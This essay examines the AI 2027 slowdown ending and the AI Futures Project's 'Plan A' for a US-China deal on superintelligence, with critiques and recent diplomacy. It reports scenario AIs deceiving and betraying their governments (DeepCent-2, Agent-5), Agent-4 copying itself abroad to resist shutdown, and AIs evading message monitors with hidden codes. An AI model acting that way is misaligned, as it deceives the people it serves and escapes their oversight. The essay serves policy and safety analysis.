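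A government considering such a treaty gets little protection from the other side's AI being aligned. In AI 2027, Beijing loses because its own AI is disloyal and the American one is willing to take advantage of that. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to China, it would have had no reason to betray the country and would have checked the American proposals for plots. Each side needs its own negotiator to be aligned but may gain if the other side's is not. Rivals therefore have a reason to withhold help with alignment when both populations need it most.

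### Criticisms of the slowdown ending

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), AI safety researcher Max Harms regards the slowdown ending as a series of optimistic miracles. That ending depends on five steps: the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain catches Agent-4, a new training method produces an aligned AI within about three months, each later AI stays aligned, and the treaty holds. If each step had an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

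Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept this. They call the ending their best guess at how people could "muddle through", with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles. They do not think anyone should aim for it, but they believe many people are aiming for something similar, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI. They invite these people to describe in detail what success would look like. If they are right about the companies, doubts about the ending also apply to the companies' plans.

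The shutdown of Agent-4 is one of the least convincing steps in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo has conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily. The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that an AI so capable and so misaligned would not "go down without a fight". In Veld's scenario, which explores that possibility, Agent-4 prepares for discovery and sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. Kokotajlo also considers the rapid grand treaty in Veld's scenario somewhat too optimistic, although such deals often occur in the team's tabletop exercises. The exercises are weak evidence that AIs would make such deals, since they show what human players would do in an AI's place.

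The blogger SE Gyges is more dismissive. *SE Gyges Response to AI 2027* (2025) complains that the scenario "solve[s] war by having the AI negotiate" and that by this stage AI is magic and can do anything imaginable. This is unfair to the treaty, for which the scenario gives an argument about hardware and defection that readers can dispute. The objection applies better to the negotiation, where the scenario gives the result and describes the method only as resembling a game-theoretic calculation.

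Gyges also mocks the idea that thousands of geniuses could not conspire on Slack, the workplace messaging service that Agent-4's copies have to use after they lose their shared memory. The scenario says only that they can no longer conspire easily, and it has weaker AIs read every message. Hidden codes would still be a problem. OpenBrain guards against them in Safer-1 by paraphrasing the model's reasoning, but the story mentions no such precaution for Agent-4's messages.

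SE Gyges's stronger point is that China's AI is misaligned in both endings and only America's is ever aligned, so making AI safe and making sure that America wins appear to be the same goal. S.K. replies that China's AI is misaligned because China never slows down, and that if China had been careful and the United States reckless, the American AI would have destroyed the world or sold Earth to the Chinese Communist Party. The reasoning in *AI 2027* works equally well with the countries reversed, but the scenario shows only one version, and a reader in Washington could easily conclude that only China's negotiator would be disloyal. The race ending should correct that impression, since Agent-5 deceives the American government just as thoroughly.

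S.K. also quotes a reply in which Kokotajlo says the scenario depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and does not show what he thinks a competent one would do. The team's own recommendation in 2026 was quite different. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin".

Many commenters on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, similarly objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, and some suspected that the forecast was an attempt to influence American policy. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a post by the Chinese outlet AI Era gave a shortened timeline that left out everything about China, so some readers may not have known that the story involved their country. This was probably self-censorship, since the original was freely available. The cuts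 removed the passages most likely to offend Beijing, but also the warning that its own AI could betray it.

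## A deal made by governments before superintelligence

Before the AIs in AI 2027 agree on Consensus-1, the US and Chinese governments pass up a chance to write a treaty themselves. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, their diplomats consider four ways for each country to check that the other is keeping an agreement on AI: intelligence agencies, chip shutdowns, monitoring devices in the hardware, and AI lie detection.

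Intelligence agencies can start checking at once, without anyone's permission. Satellites can spot a large datacentre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new AI or serving customers, and spies may miss a small site. Switching the chips off makes checking easier, because an inspector only has to confirm that a building is drawing almost no power. But both countries then lose everything useful the chips were doing, and any hidden chips become more valuable.

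Monitoring devices would avoid much of that cost, because they could let a datacentre keep serving customers while they report any attempt to train a new model. But they take time to build and install, and each country has to be sure that the other hasn't tampered with them. With AI lie detection, one country could ask the other's officials about secret datacentres and uncover things that inspectors miss. But even a detector that both sides trusted wouldn't reveal a secret site if the officials questioned didn't know about it.

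Fifteen months after AI 2027 appeared, four of its five authors and two new colleagues published a plan for a deal that governments could make before superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that the main obstacle is political rather than technical.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is another scenario, written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Unlike the treaty in *AI 2027*, the deal in this scenario is a recommendation. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, and they call Plan A the least bad plan they know of.

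The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Plan C slows them down only as far as the American lead allows, and Plan B adds attempts to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps through sabotage. Plan S shuts down AI development. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that talks with China fail in the stories for Plans B, C and D because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

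AI development continues under Plan A. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue.

### How each country would check the other

Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten how the checks would work, starting with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they did.

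The governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in datacentres too large to hide easily, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of all existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed datacentres, where the other side's auditors could check that the monitoring equipment was installed and working. Alexander expects it to take one or two years to get this equipment ready. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost below $10 billion and estimates that each new datacentre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more.

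As another check, research datacentres would publish logs of their work as it happened, so that rival companies and foreign governments could look for dangerous experiments. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could cheat between visits or persuade a few officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless. Companies wouldn't have to publish conversations with customers or release their models' weights.

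The missing 1.5% of chips limits how long the deal can safely last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a hidden project to be much faster should be even more worried about the present, because if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could probably do it in a few months.

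That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce. While the deal lasts, the large datacentres are deliberately kept below full speed, so a hidden project could overtake them without matching that speed. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

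Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. Even if it wanted a deal and kept its promises, it might still be unable to prove to Washington that it wasn't hiding anything.

### If one country leaves

Both countries would keep building datacentres during the deal, which would make a later race much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, would run about five times faster with ten times as much compute. On these figures, an explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

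Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the datacentres the other has built since the deal. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new datacentres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in a country such as Canada. Each could then seize or destroy its rival's datacentres without attacking the rival's home territory.

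If one country left and the other carried out the threat, both would lose their new datacentres and fall back on stored chips equal to what they had before the deal. By Forethought's figures for 2040, China's compute would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. But China would keep everything it had learned from published American research, so the original balance would only partly return.

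Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would deter them from punishing a cheat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American datacentres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and it would expect the same in return. By then these would make up most of the physical economy, so China might hesitate, and a delay of even a few days could be fatal.

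Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that carrying out the threat should do enormous damage, because governments might otherwise use it in ordinary trade disputes. He expects them to carry it out only to prevent something they fear even more. He concedes that they might not act if a rival's attempt at superintelligence seemed probably safe, but thinks the world would still have gained several years to study the risks.

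Those years would be valuable, but by Davidson's figures a breakdown late in the deal could be far more dangerous than one at the start. He leans towards banning new datacentres at first and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that governments can't make people forget an algorithm, whereas they can destroy a datacentre.

### What the AIs would do

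People negotiate Plan A, and Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much like American and Soviet staff during the Second World War. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning while they work. American regulators want a ban, but their Chinese counterparts don't. The President calls Xi Jinping, and after an argument full of threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

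The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes before the two sides start destroying datacentres. It contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are meant to produce outcomes that don't just depend on which side is stronger. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one.

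Under Plan A, leaders could correct a bad rule, but they could also fail to agree on any rule. Consensus-1 has nearly the opposite problem, because it would apply the treaty even if both governments thought it had misread the text.

AIs would gradually do more of the enforcement. Inside the guarded datacentres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch each AI and report anything suspicious to people. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, notes that AIs would be weak enforcers at first but would improve considerably. It also says that good lie detectors would make the deal more stable, because anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. Plan A relies on independent companies in many countries to build these detectors, so that no government has to depend on its rival's.

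Davidson suggests giving AIs a larger role than Plan A does. As the stock of compute grows, he would consider programming highly reliable AIs to bomb datacentres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. The threat would be more believable because no politician could back down, which is also why Consensus-1 makes a treaty more believable. But a false alarm could wreck both economies.

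Something closer to Consensus-1 appears around 2040. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, people hand over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but AIs would control the nuclear weapons and could refuse an order to use them in a coup. Different countries might give their AIs different values, and the AIs would settle any conflicts through bargaining that people couldn't understand.

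AIs would therefore again bargain for rival countries and protect the peace between them, but this time after about a decade of public research into whether the AIs were loyal. The handover might still be hard to reverse, since an AI that could block a coup could also block a government that tried to take back its missiles.

| | Consensus-1 treaty in the slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | July 2028, three months after Safer-4 reaches superintelligence | 2029, about 11 years before superintelligence |
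| Who negotiates | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Government officials |
| Who enforces the deal | Consensus-1 | Both governments, with growing help from AIs |
| What governments must trust | The AIs that designed Consensus-1 | Inspectors, monitoring equipment and the rival's restraint |
| Can a government leave? | Probably not, once most chips have changed | Yes, at the risk of losing its new datacentres, at least until the handover around 2040 |

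The public would have to trust governments too. The forum post warns that officials could read almost everything people did with AI. Worldwide, companies could use the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s, an advanced chip from 2022, for services that guarantee not to keep users' data, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s would have no such guarantee. The author who replied said that Plan A would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share. This improvement would be easy to write into the deal, but governments with access to the datacentres could later go back on it.

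### Who would gain from the deal

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning it should work even if each country expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman disputes this, arguing that each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips and the people who settle disputes. His main objection is that verification can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to accept the terms or to stay in the deal as its power changes.

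Plan A would appeal to Beijing because it offers American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Friedman thinks those same terms would make it unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. He also doubts that a president could reorganise private companies and datacentres so quickly, given the powers of Congress and the courts.

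Kokotajlo agrees that public research would be a serious concession to China, but says the United States would keep a lead in compute even as it gave up its lead in algorithms, and that negotiators could adjust the terms until both sides accepted them. He also thinks Americans have their own reasons to want the deal. A race could lead to a world war or to AIs that nobody controls, and even a victory might give a president or a CEO enough power to end American democracy.

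Whether the two governments could find acceptable terms depends largely on how dangerous each thinks a race would be. Suppose winning is worth 100, and the United States puts its chance of winning at 80% while China puts its own at 40%. The United States then expects 80 from racing and China expects 40, so no division of the 100 could satisfy both. If both came to believe AI had a 30% chance of defeating them both, they would expect 56 and 28, which leaves room for a deal. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take this danger very seriously now and believe that time is on their side. He expects that to change, but Friedman replies that they could understand the danger fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

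According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A at 3–15%, and their analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours reports a slightly higher range, 5–20%, for the adoption of Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

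In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development. He asked whether China would pause as well.

Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A gave this question too much weight. He would start with American regulation, for example by making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%. It should slow China too, because Chinese companies copy many ideas from American ones. This argument is plausible for a modest slowdown, but during a long pause China would eventually run out of American ideas to copy and could move ahead with its own.

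### The official talks

The United States and China are discussing much smaller steps. Their leaders first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. A planned second round didn't take place after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

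In September, Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue within trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the countries agreed to meet again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

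US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue on "superintelligence" should prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

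The announced plans include no limits on training and no inspections of datacentres. They are closer to the first steps Friedman recommends, which include crisis hotlines and common tests for dangerous capabilities. Even the incident channel was still vague just before the summit. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.
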